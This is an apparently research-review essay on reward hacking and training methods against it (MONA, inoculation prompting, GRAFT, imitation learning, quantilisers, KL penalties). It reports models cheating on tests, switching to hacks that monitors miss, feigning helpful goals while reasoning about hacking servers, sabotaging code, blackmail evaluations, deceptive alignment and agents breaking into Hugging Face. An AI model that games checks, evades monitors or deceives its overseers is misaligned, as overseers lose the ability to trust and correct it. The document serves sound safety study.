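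The term "process supervision" has caused some confusion. Lindner said that some people once used it for exactly what MONA does, but that it now usually means rewarding each step and training on the sum of the rewards. Ordinary RL also had step rewards in the MONA experiments, and it still produced cheating. Rewarding steps does not prevent multi-step hacking if the training passes later rewards back to earlier steps, because the agent then learns steps that look good to the overseer and also set up a high score later.

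In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (October 2026), Wu, Wang and Yao proved when policies that are optimal for step rewards are also optimal for the final outcome. This is true of every such policy if and only if, at each point in a task, every action that is best according to the total of the step rewards is also best according to the final reward.

They tested this on small tasks in which an agent has to guess a hidden answer and can pay to consult tools first. Agents trained on the final result acted much like an ideal planner, while agents trained only on immediate progress acted like a planner that looks one step ahead. The researchers then gave each step a share of the credit for later progress and gradually increased that share. The agents' choices switched from the short-sighted planner's to the ideal planner's when the share was between 0.5 and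 0.7. Above about 0.9, the step rewards no longer conflicted with the best outcome in the cases tested. Wu and colleagues found a similar difference between outcome rewards and immediate rewards in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model.

This shows that short-sighted training can lead to worse results when the step rewards contain too little foresight. However, the theorem assumes that the final reward is correct. In the example with the tests, writing trivial tests earns the highest final reward, so step rewards that meet the theorem's condition preserve the hack. Wu and colleagues discuss a standard method that always meets the condition, which gives a bonus for progress and subtracts it by the end. A bonus of 0.5 for thorough tests would briefly make them look better, but the totals would return to 1.6 for thorough tests and 2.0 for trivial ones. MONA is useful in this example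 because it breaks the condition. Developers should want step rewards that preserve the best outcome if the final reward is trustworthy, but may otherwise need step rewards that change it.

### What MONA gives up and leaves unsolved

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer never sees the point of the strategy's steps. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the move baffled top players and first looked like a blunder, and it would be difficult or impossible to teach with MONA. Avoiding such moves has no benefit in Go, because the game's reward is perfectly specified. In a business or a laboratory, an incomprehensible plan with a high score might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in the scoring.

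Filan, who knows Go well, thought the example was less damaging than it sounds. Commentators found the move unusual but soon saw some sense in it, and players can understand many other surprising moves by looking about ten moves ahead. He suggested training a Go program using a strong amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected such a program could become clearly superhuman, because judging a move is easier than finding it. He said the same of research, where he often recognises a good proposal that he would not have thought of himself. MONA could therefore plausibly produce very capable agents, but the Go experiment would be a much better guide than intuition.

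In the MONA experiments, the alignment tax depends on what counts as performance. On the coding task it was negative, since MONA produced better programs than ordinary RL. On the loan task, the model trained with MONA lost accuracy that it could get only by using nationality, which the researchers did not want it to use. The researchers deliberately gave both tasks a flawed reward. Ordinary RL would not have this disadvantage on a task with a sound reward, and Lindner did not claim that MONA could match it there.

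MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, an agent can write thorough tests and then a program that looks up the expected answer to each one. Models in the experiment sometimes did this, and the penalty for long programs discouraged it. Flattery is another example of single-step hacking. RLHF usually trains a chatbot on one response at a time, so Lindner considered it nearly a form of MONA already. MONA therefore adds little for chatbots and matters mainly for agents that work through many steps.

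The length of a step determines how much of the problem MONA covers. If an agent works for a whole day before anyone judges it, that day's work is a single step, and MONA prevents nothing within it. Lindner suggested judging the agent's approach after an hour instead. His rule was to use the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. AI assistance for the overseer, such as debate, could make longer steps safe. For a strongly superhuman agent, the safe length might be very short, and nobody knows how much that would reduce the agent's ability.

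Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect reward hacks and fix them before they did serious harm, so it made more sense to improve monitoring than to accept MONA's drawbacks. They expected this to change as agents became more capable. For example, an agent trained with RL to make money might discover that it can send ransomware by email. A scanner would probably catch the ransomware at first. But if developers penalised the agent whenever the scanner raised an alarm, ordinary RL could teach it to compress the ransomware so that the scanner missed it. Under MONA, compressing the ransomware would earn no extra reward unless the overseer thought it was useful.

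The case for waiting has been weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People detected the attack only after it had done the kind of harm that monitoring was supposed to prevent. If the agents learned such behaviour from long-horizon RL, MONA might have made it less likely. But METR's investigation covered what the agents did during a test, and it did not establish which part of their training was responsible.

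## Can an imperfect reward be used if its side effects are contained?

MONA removes the incentive to set up later hacks, but a model can still cheat within a single step, and developers rarely find every flaw in a reward before training starts. Some researchers therefore accept that training will sometimes reward cheating, and try to limit what the model learns from it. For example, if a party-planning agent learns to write fake guest reviews, these researchers want to stop it from also learning to lie to the host about the bill, and if possible to remove the reviewing habit before anyone uses the agent.

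### How learning to cheat can change other behaviour

The best-known evidence that cheating spreads comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, which an AI writes to resemble ordinary training data. They then trained the model by RL on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models, choosing tasks with loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem.

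The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked about its goals, it reasoned that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then replied that it wanted to be helpful. It told a user whose sister had drunk bleach that this was no big deal. It also cooperated with malicious actors. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on the code for their own paper, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of cases.

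Ordinary RLHF only partly repaired the damage. Afterwards the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved on tasks where it acted as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's experiments: preventing the cheating, using more varied requests in RLHF, and changing the instructions during RL. The last takes the least work because it requires only one line of text. In one version the line was "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", with the explanation that this would help the researchers understand their training tasks. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

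The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that models warned against cheating ended up the most misaligned, and models encouraged to cheat ended up the least misaligned. The reward was the same in both cases, so when the models cheated, RL rewarded the warned ones for disobeying their instructions and the encouraged ones for following them.

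Other groups have had trouble reproducing the spread from cheating to broader misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at AISI with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models reliably learned to cheat, but serious misalignment appeared in only some training runs, and changing the instructions brought no measurable benefit. Another group trained a model to cheat by RL alone, without synthetic documents, and saw no egregious misalignment.

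Golechha and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the β term in the RLHF formula, affects how far cheating spreads. With a higher penalty, a 32-billion-parameter model's written reasoning was more often unfaithful to what the model did. They suggest that a model that cheats without reasoning about it may have less to generalise from. If this guess is right, the spread of cheating depends on training details that developers choose for other reasons.

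### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out when people use the model. Two separate papers, one by Tan and colleagues and one by Wichers and colleagues, introduced the method in October 2025, at first for supervised fine-tuning.

Tan and colleagues illustrated this by fine-tuning a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example. When they removed that line after training, the model answered in English, in capitals.

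Wichers and colleagues used the same technique against cheating. Some of their training examples were programs that worked only on the given tests, so they changed the prompts to ask for such programs. Anthropic's summary of their work reports that the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour, without a substantial loss in the abilities the data was meant to teach. The prompts that most strongly brought out the behaviour before training worked best. Developers can therefore compare prompts without a training run for each one.

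RL adds a complication, because the model produces its own training examples. An instruction to cheat makes it cheat more, and sooner, which leaves fewer honest attempts to learn from. Recontextualisation avoids this by adding the instruction later. The model makes its attempts under the normal prompt, and developers insert the permission to cheat only when they use those attempts to update the model:

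| Method | Prompt during the attempt | Prompt during the update | Prompt in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Inoculation prompting | Cheating allowed | Cheating allowed | Normal |
| Recontextualisation | Normal | Cheating allowed | Normal |

The results for RL are mixed. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of several remedies on a small model, found that inoculation prompting gave modest protection against cheating, but the effect varied between runs and the method somewhat reduced performance. Inoculation prompting worked much better in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, but their aim was to stop the misbehaviour from spreading, which may be easier than stopping the cheating.

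### Why would permission to cheat help?

One explanation is that the model learns to associate cheating with bad characters during pretraining, because it is trained on a great deal of text in which cheats are also liars and saboteurs. If RL then rewards cheating, the model may become more like such a character in general. When the model has permission to cheat, cheating is just following instructions, so rewarding it no longer favours a bad character.

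Another explanation, which Tan and colleagues favoured, is about surprise. Training changes a model most when an example is unlikely by the model's own estimate. Suppose the model gives a particular answer the probability p. In standard fine-tuning, each example of that answer pushes up the model's internal score for it in proportion to

1 − p

If the model would give the cheating answer only 1% of the time, the push is 0.99. If an instruction to cheat raises this to 80%, the push falls to 0.2. The training examples are the same, but they push the model to change much less, so less of the change carries over to other situations.

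Another possible explanation is that the model learns to cheat only when the unusual prompt is present, and the prompt is absent when people use the model. Riché and Warncke argued in 2026 that this effect, which they call conditionalisation, confounds results on inoculation prompting. It can't fully explain the results for Anthropic's models, though. If any distinctive prompt were enough, a prompt that forbade cheating should have protected them too, but it had the opposite effect.

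### When the model only seems to believe that cheating is fine

If what matters is how the model thinks about cheating, developers might be able to change it before RL begins, without changing the RL prompts. That would let them protect a model against later training they don't control. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model.

Researchers generated about 56,000 synthetic documents, or 200 million tokens (short pieces of text). The documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. One was a history of how AI safety researchers learned to love exploits. The model trained on these documents spoke favourably of reward hacking, held to this view in debates, and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did.

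The researchers then trained it with RL on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. A correct program fails such tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. For comparison, they trained the original model on the same problems, with and without an inoculation prompt stating that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

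Misalignment was measured as the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another AI probed the model for bad behaviour. The other two came from stories that tempted the model to use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, or to frame a colleague for a financial offence.

| Training | Misalignment after learning to cheat |
|---|---|
| RL with no protection | 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs |
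| RL with an inoculation prompt | About the same as in models that never learned to cheat |
| Synthetic documents, then RL | 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs |

The documents made the problem worse. All four runs with them scored higher than all five unprotected runs, which would happen by chance only once in 126 times (p = 0.008). Some of the difference existed before RL, because the documents alone made the model more willing to use blackmail. But the difference remains when the blackmail test is excluded (p = 0.016).

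Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override an association between cheating and being a bad character that the model had already learned in pretraining. To check that documents can influence later training at all, they wrote another set, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. The original model had no such association. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat through RL, the model cited consequences as the reason for its ethical choices much more often. Neither the documents nor the RL had this effect alone. It seems easier to create a new association than to break an old one. The first set of documents may even have strengthened the old association by discussing reward hacking and alignment together so often.

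This result counts somewhat against the surprise explanation. The documents made the model start cheating sooner, so cheating should have been less surprising, yet the misalignment grew. Conditionalisation fits better, because developers can remove a prompt before people use the model but can't remove what the model has read. An inoculation prompt also still worked on the model that had read the documents, although one version was unreliable on that model. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the experiment used one model and one set of tasks, and its 200 million tokens are far fewer than the trillions used in pretraining.

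The model passed every test of whether it held the intended belief. The tests were quite thorough, but they did not predict how it would respond to further training. This is a problem for anyone who wants to verify a safer training method.

### Confining the cheating to parameters that developers delete

Inoculation prompting doesn't need a monitor, but many developers have one. The obvious ways to use it are to penalise the cheating it flags or to discard the flagged attempts. Both still reward cheating that the monitor misses, as Baker and colleagues found with penalties. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simple penalties failed in most runs even with fairly accurate monitors, though more careful designs did better.

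Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, proposed another use for the monitor in October 2026. Their method, GRAFT, lets the model learn to cheat but tries to keep what it learns in a removable set of parameters:

1. Developers add two sets of new parameters to a pretrained model. One set is for keeping and the other for removal. The original parameters stay fixed.
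2. The model attempts the tasks with both sets switched on and receives the ordinary, flawed reward.
3. The monitor reads each attempt. If it flags nothing, training updates both sets. If it flags cheating, training updates only the removable set, at double strength.
4. In between, the model practises other tasks that offer no way to cheat, with the removable set switched off. This keeps it working well in the form that people will use.
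5. After training, developers delete the removable set.

In symbols, the updates to the two sets are roughly

kept set: U + 0 · F + A
removable set: U + 2 · F

where U is the update from unflagged attempts, F the update from flagged attempts, and A the update from the practice tasks. The idea of sending updates to chosen parts of a network comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, who described it as expanding the network, routing what it learns, and then deleting the unwanted part.

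Cheating that the monitor misses still updates both sets, but Ward and colleagues give three reasons why it may not survive the deletion. The simplest is that cheating openly still earns the full reward. A party planner that is penalized when the monitor catches it faking reviews has to find a subtler trick, but under GRAFT it can go on faking them, so it has little to gain from looking for another.

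The other two reasons apply when the model cheats in ways the monitor misses. The removable set may already have made cheating in general more likely, so each undetected case is less surprising and changes the kept set less. This is the same effect as in inoculation prompting. Alternatively, most of the update may go to the removable set because it already contains the features that cheating uses. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for this last mechanism weak.

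### What GRAFT achieved

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, played a number game. The model has to combine a list of numbers, using each one once, to reach a target. It writes its answer as a short program and also returns a copy of the test that checks the answer, so it can tamper with the test. It can replace the test with one that always passes, remove the rule about using each number once, or swap in an easier problem. The monitor caught every replaced test and nothing else.

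| Training | Share of attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | More than half |
| RL with a penalty for flagged cheating | About 26% |
| Both new sets learn from everything, then one is deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Close to 0% |

With the penalty, the model stopped replacing the test and removed the rule about the numbers instead. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training, but discarding the removable set eliminated almost all cheating. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the finished model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before RL, about as large a gain as any other method produced. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the resulting model solved fewer problems. In a variant where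 only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

Ward and colleagues also trained a tiny 135-million-parameter model on six artificial tasks. In one, the model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and a flawed reward gives extra points for words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but not "indeed". Penalising flagged answers produced a model that said "indeed" all the time. Across the six tasks, both penalising and discarding flagged attempts led to a lot of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. GRAFT left less cheating than any other method they tested, and the model still improved at the tasks.

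The largest experiment used fine-tuning instead of RL. Qwen3-32B learned from recordings of other AI agents doing programming tasks, and half of the recordings involved cheating. The researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating recordings, as if a monitor had missed the rest. They then gave the GRAFT model 99 new tasks and told it to cheat. It never did, while a model trained only on honest recordings cheated about 30% of the time. Both models solved the same share of tasks honestly.

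This is surprising because a perfect filter should be the best result a monitor could achieve. But a model that refuses to cheat when asked is also failing to follow instructions, which developers may not want. When models were not asked to cheat, most methods kept cheating rates below about 5%, and the experiment was too small to tell those methods apart. Each method also had only one training run.

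### Where GRAFT falls short

GRAFT often does worse than a penalty on the intended task. Ward and colleagues suggest two causes. First, unflagged attempts update both sets of parameters, so some useful skills may end up in the removable set and be lost when it is removed. Second, nothing discourages cheating during training, so the model may come to cheat in every attempt, which would leave no honest attempts for RL to reinforce.

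It can also fail to remove the cheating when the hacks that the monitor catches are so different from those it misses that learning one kind in the removable set has no effect on the other.

The practice tasks are another possible obstacle, because developers have to be confident that the model can't cheat on them. GRAFT did about as well without them in the number game, but in the artificial tasks, leaving them out reduced performance almost to zero in two cases and below the untrained model's in a third. Ward and colleagues got good results in those tasks by practising on the original task with a penalty, which brings back a little of the pressure to evade the monitor.

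The experiments also favoured GRAFT because the researchers chose tasks and monitors for which penalties were known to fail. They did not measure how often this happens in practice. The monitors in the RL experiments were simple rules with one clear blind spot, whereas a developer would probably use a language model, whose mistakes are less regular. A commenter on the *Gradient Routing* post was unsure whether methods of this kind could ever bring the alignment tax below tenfold, but gave no calculation. Later results show no sign of such a large loss in ability, though no one has tried GRAFT on a frontier model.

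### Do these methods leave the cheating in place?

A coding assistant that cheats on 99% of its tasks is a bad coding assistant, even if it is honest about everything else. That is a fair criticism of the result MacDiarmid and colleagues got by changing the instructions. The models that Jose and Stastny protected with a prompt also cheated almost every time by the end of training, although the tasks those models were given had no honest solution.

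The results with GRAFT are the best answer, because the cheating itself almost disappeared. Inoculation prompting has also reduced cheating in supervised fine-tuning and, to some extent, in RL.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tried a different way to remove it. Here an algorithm improves a written prompt and leaves the model's parameters alone, so whatever it learns about cheating is there to read. Another model then edits the cheating out of the prompt. In a task called Word Chain, this had the following effect:

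| Prompt | Cheating rate | True performance |
|---|---|---|
| After optimisation | 47% | 0.39 |
| Edited with a description of the hack | 25% | 0.49 |
| Edited with only a general definition of cheating | 43% | 0.41 |

The editor given a specific definition of the cheating removed about half of it, and true performance rose. The editor given only a general definition removed little, because it did not flag instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". On two other tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. The margins of error are wide. Developers can use this method only where a better prompt is enough to improve the model.

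*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes giving models a harmless motive for cheating. Before RL, developers would train the model to care about its score on the current task, in a way that is easy to satisfy. When RL then rewards cheating, it should strengthen this motive instead of a more dangerous one, much as a dam's spillway carries off excess water before it can flow over the top and erode the structure. Developers would try to neutralise the motive when people use the model. *Early-stage empirical work on spillway motivations* reports some success in reducing cheating in use, even after RL had reinforced it.

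A more basic objection is that all these methods leave an incentive to cheat during training. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that whenever breaking a rule brings more reward than keeping it, even after penalties, training can lead a model to treat the rule as an obstacle. Alignment training may not help, because a model that can distinguish it from task training can learn to obey only during alignment training. In Baum's view, a safe method is one where more training makes the model safer.

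Baum analyzes penalties from monitors, which GRAFT avoids, but the concern about models that obey only in some settings also applies to inoculation prompting. A model that learns to cheat when it has permission may act as though it has permission when nobody gave it. Deleting parameters is more robust here because no prompt can restore them, but it helps only if the cheating behavior was stored in those parameters.

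Containment also can't teach the model what it failed to learn while it was cheating. If a task is so hard that the model never solves it honestly, GRAFT can delete the cheating, but the model still can't do the task. For such tasks, developers need a way to teach the honest solution, perhaps by having the model learn from someone who already knows it.

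## Is copying humans a safe substitute for reinforcement learning?

A person who knows the honest way to do a task can demonstrate it for a model to copy. Training a model only to copy people does not teach it to write a feedback form that asks only about the cake, unless human hosts write such forms.

### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025) observe in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they did. A model that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor copy of a human. Imitation learning trains such differences away, whereas RL strengthens whatever behavior earns the most reward. Cohen and Hutter therefore want regulators to treat imitation learners differently from agents trained to plan over the long term.

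The reasoning extends to any harm that people almost never cause, because a good enough copy will almost never cause it either. It is less reassuring about everyday harms, since people lie, pad invoices and cut corners, and a faithful copy will do so about as often. The reasoning also depends on the copy staying faithful in new situations, which emergent misalignment gives some reason to doubt.

Nobody in the training data has ever had a real chance to take over the world, so the data can't show what a person would do with one. A single AI copy of a person, with human abilities, probably wouldn't get that chance. This is less certain for a million copies working together at many times human speed.

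### Could the copy contain an agent with other aims?

Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter discuss concern what happens inside a very good predictor. To predict people who plan, a model has to do some planning itself, and perhaps part of it will start planning toward its own goals.

In one version, which goes back to Yudkowsky, part of the model decides what to think about in order to predict accurately. That part might realise it could predict better if it controlled all the world's computers. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only ever affected the calculation it is part of. They argue that the simplest explanation of its experience is that its influence ends there, so it has no reason to consider effects on the outside world.

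In 2016, Christiano suggested that a predictor that considers a very wide range of hypotheses might include one in which intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will later insert a few deliberate errors that serve their own interests. He claims only that this argument might be right. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a hypothesis has to specify which world the beings are copying and where in it the data comes from. They argue that a hypothesis describing the same world without the beings is simpler, so the predictor should favor it.

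Deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, is the objection closest to current worries about AI. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training so that training doesn't change its goals, and acts on them later. In an imitation learner, one part of the network would predict what a human would do, and an agent elsewhere in the network would output that prediction until it had an opportunity to pursue its own goals.

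Cohen and Hutter doubt that training would preserve such an agent. Its only useful job is to approve the imitator's answer every time, which takes no intelligence. Training would therefore tend to replace it with something that always approves, or use its parameters for something more useful. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

They also argue that the agent would have no reason to believe that the world continues after the current training step. This argument seems weaker for language models, whose training data includes a great deal about how developers train and release such models. At least one current model, Claude Fable 5.2, cheats much less when told that it is in a benchmark. But that model was also trained with RL, so its behaviour is weak evidence about models trained only by imitation.

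### Small errors and asking for help

A copy can go wrong even if it has no secret aims. Suppose an AI party planner that copies a human makes a mistake in 0.1% of the situations the human usually gets into. After its first mistake, such as booking two bands for the same hour, it may be in a situation the human never got into, where it has nothing to copy and makes more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that for an error rate ε and a task of T steps, the total error can be as high as T²ε. For the party planner, that is 10 mistakes in 100 steps, instead of the 0.1 that one might expect. They also found a way to train the copy that reduces the total error to about Tε, if it is usually possible to recover from mistakes.

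Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied the harder case where the learner never gets to start again, like a driver with only one car. Their imitator keeps learning while it works and asks the human when it is unsure:

1. It keeps a large set of hypotheses about how the human chooses, and gives more weight to those that have predicted the human's choices well.
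2. It selects the leading hypotheses. A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all those ranked at or above it. A smaller α lets in more hypotheses and makes the imitator more cautious.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities, and with whatever probability is left over, it asks the human to choose.

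For example, two leading hypotheses might disagree about which venue a host would book:

| | Hall | Garden | Boat | Ask the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

The imitator won't book the boat on its own while a leading hypothesis rules it out. If the hypothesis that correctly describes the host is among the leading ones, the imitator is never more likely than the host to take a given action on its own. The host chooses whenever the imitator asks, and including those cases makes each action at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the host were in charge, where θ is the chance of asking. If θ is 1% at each of 100 steps, these factors multiply to 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. A disaster that the host would cause once in 10,000 parties would then happen at most about once in 3,700.

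The correct hypothesis stays among the leading ones throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its weight at the start. Setting α to a thousandth of w makes this 99.9%. The number of questions is limited by

E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Since the right-hand side is finite, θ can't stay above any fixed level forever, so the imitator eventually asks less and less often.

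The formula gives only a very weak guarantee about how soon that happens. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million hypotheses and ran for 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which required a recommendation. Over 20 runs, it asked the agent an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever left. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the right-hand side of the formula is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this example. The imitator did far better than the theory guarantees, but its task was very simple.

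The guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses describes the human correctly, and no real model of a person is exactly correct. Developers also need to estimate w in order to choose α, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general advice on how to do this.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the weighted hypotheses with the assumption that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Even under this assumption, any learner that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in a setting where no mistake is irreparable, both the extra risk and the rate of questions can fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a 2025 follow-up, extends this result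 to learners that also try to maximise reward.

### Choosing from the best of what people do

Copying a typical host produces typical parties. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser, which uses a score to improve on this without fully trusting the score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser takes the actions a human might choose, ranks them by expected score, and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

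With q = 0.1, it might collect 1,000 plans like those a human host would write and pick one of the 100 with the highest scores. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 human plans would end in disaster. In the worst case, the score is so badly designed that every disastrous plan lands in the top tenth. The quantiliser then picks a disastrous plan 1 time in 1,000, which is 10 times as often as the human. In general,

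P(disaster with the quantiliser) ≤ P(disaster with the human) / q

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan has no such limit, so it will pick a disastrous plan whenever that plan scores highest.

Developers can approximate a quantiliser by having a language model that predicts human behaviour write N plans, then using the best one. This makes any particular plan at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample. However, *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a single sample is only as good as a random person's work, and that exceptional human work is by definition rare. The model has to write about a million plans to find one that a person would write once in a million attempts, and this also makes the limit on risk a million times looser.

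The guarantee also gets weaker when the agent makes many separate decisions. If it uses q = 0.1 for each one, a disaster that takes five unusual steps in a row could become 10⁵ times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Ranking whole plans avoids this multiplication, but someone has to score each plan before the agent carries out any of it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy distribution of actions would come from, and how developers should set q. Lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. This is a serious problem for a method meant to be competitive, because developers under pressure will be tempted to keep lowering q a little further.

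Quantilising can still be worthwhile when the score is flawed. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) concludes that a quantilising agent may get much less measured reward than an ordinary RL agent, but often gets more true reward.

### RL with a penalty for leaving the base model

Developers already use a softer way of staying near human behaviour, the KL penalty in RLHF. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that training with this penalty amounts to updating the base model's probabilities in the light of the reward. The best policy is

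π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

so the exponential takes the place of the quantiliser's fixed limit 1/q. Say that a disastrous plan has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base model, and that a faulty reward gives it 1 and every other plan 0. With β = 0.5, the plan becomes about 7 times as likely, which is still rare. With β = 0.1, its weight grows by a factor of 22,000, and the policy chooses it 69% of the time.

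A developer could respond by choosing β carefully. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even this may fail, because the base model only predicts what people do. Suppose a host would never insult the guests. A predictor that has never seen this particular kind of party is uncertain, so it gives insults a probability of, say, 1 in 1,000. A policy that always insults the guests then incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, whereas the penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the real host's behavior.

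The policy can exploit this uncertainty when something happens for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the new event is simple to describe, some policy will earn nearly the maximum reward with a small total penalty. The penalty depends on how complicated the event and the reward are, not on how long the policy continues. A careful predictor always assigns some probability to simple patterns of behaviour, and once a pattern has begun, it assigns a high probability to the pattern continuing. The policy therefore incurs most of the penalty at the start. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring, as the developers of self-driving cars have found.

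The researchers looked for this effect in Mixtral, an open language model. An RL agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was both the base model and the student. They fixed the total KL penalty the agent could build up over a conversation at either 10 or 20.

The agents learned to say nothing, because students often stay silent when the teacher does, and the scorer treated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5 every time. With a budget of 20, the agent used enough of it early on to establish mutual silence, and continuing the silence then used almost none of the rest. With a budget of 10, it managed this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to the trained agent's 85% of the time with the smaller budget and 89% of the time with the larger.

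A budget of 10 allows a policy to take any action that the base model gives a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you", so the agent probably stayed closer to the base model than to the people the model had learned from. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of silence, so a small average penalty per word is not reassuring.

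The experiment used six trained agents and a crude reward, and the worst result was a rude teacher. It supports the argument about simple patterns, but not the more worrying claim that the best way to earn reward will be simple. The penalty may be adequate for some rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that it works if very large errors in the reward are rare enough. If they are more common, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. Such errors seemed rare enough in the reward models the paper measured, though this may not hold for future ones.

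### Remedies for the penalty

Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from 2021 as the base model. It never gives an action a higher probability than the human would, if the correct hypothesis is among the leading ones. A policy that stays close to this imitator is therefore guaranteed to stay at least as close to the human. The policy has to ask for help when no permitted action remains. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where mistakes could be catastrophic.

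*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a similar method that works with existing models. Suppose two models would each write a certain sabotaged program 1 time in a million, and a third, untrustworthy model would write it 1 time in 10. The algorithm has a randomly chosen model write a program, then accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities the models give that program, divided by the average of all three. For the sabotaged program, this is about 1 in 33,000. If the algorithm accepts nothing in R attempts, it gives no answer. The overall risk is at most R times the average risk of the two safest models, and nobody needs to know which two those are. The main obstacle is that even harmless models often give very different probabilities to the same long answer, so the algorithm may refuse too often to be competitive.

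In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), researchers instead trained the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar answers, and the policy then did better without a KL penalty than with one. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) identifies another drawback of the penalty. The base model sometimes produces bad outputs itself, and once a policy maximises the penalised reward, making those outputs any rarer lowers that reward.

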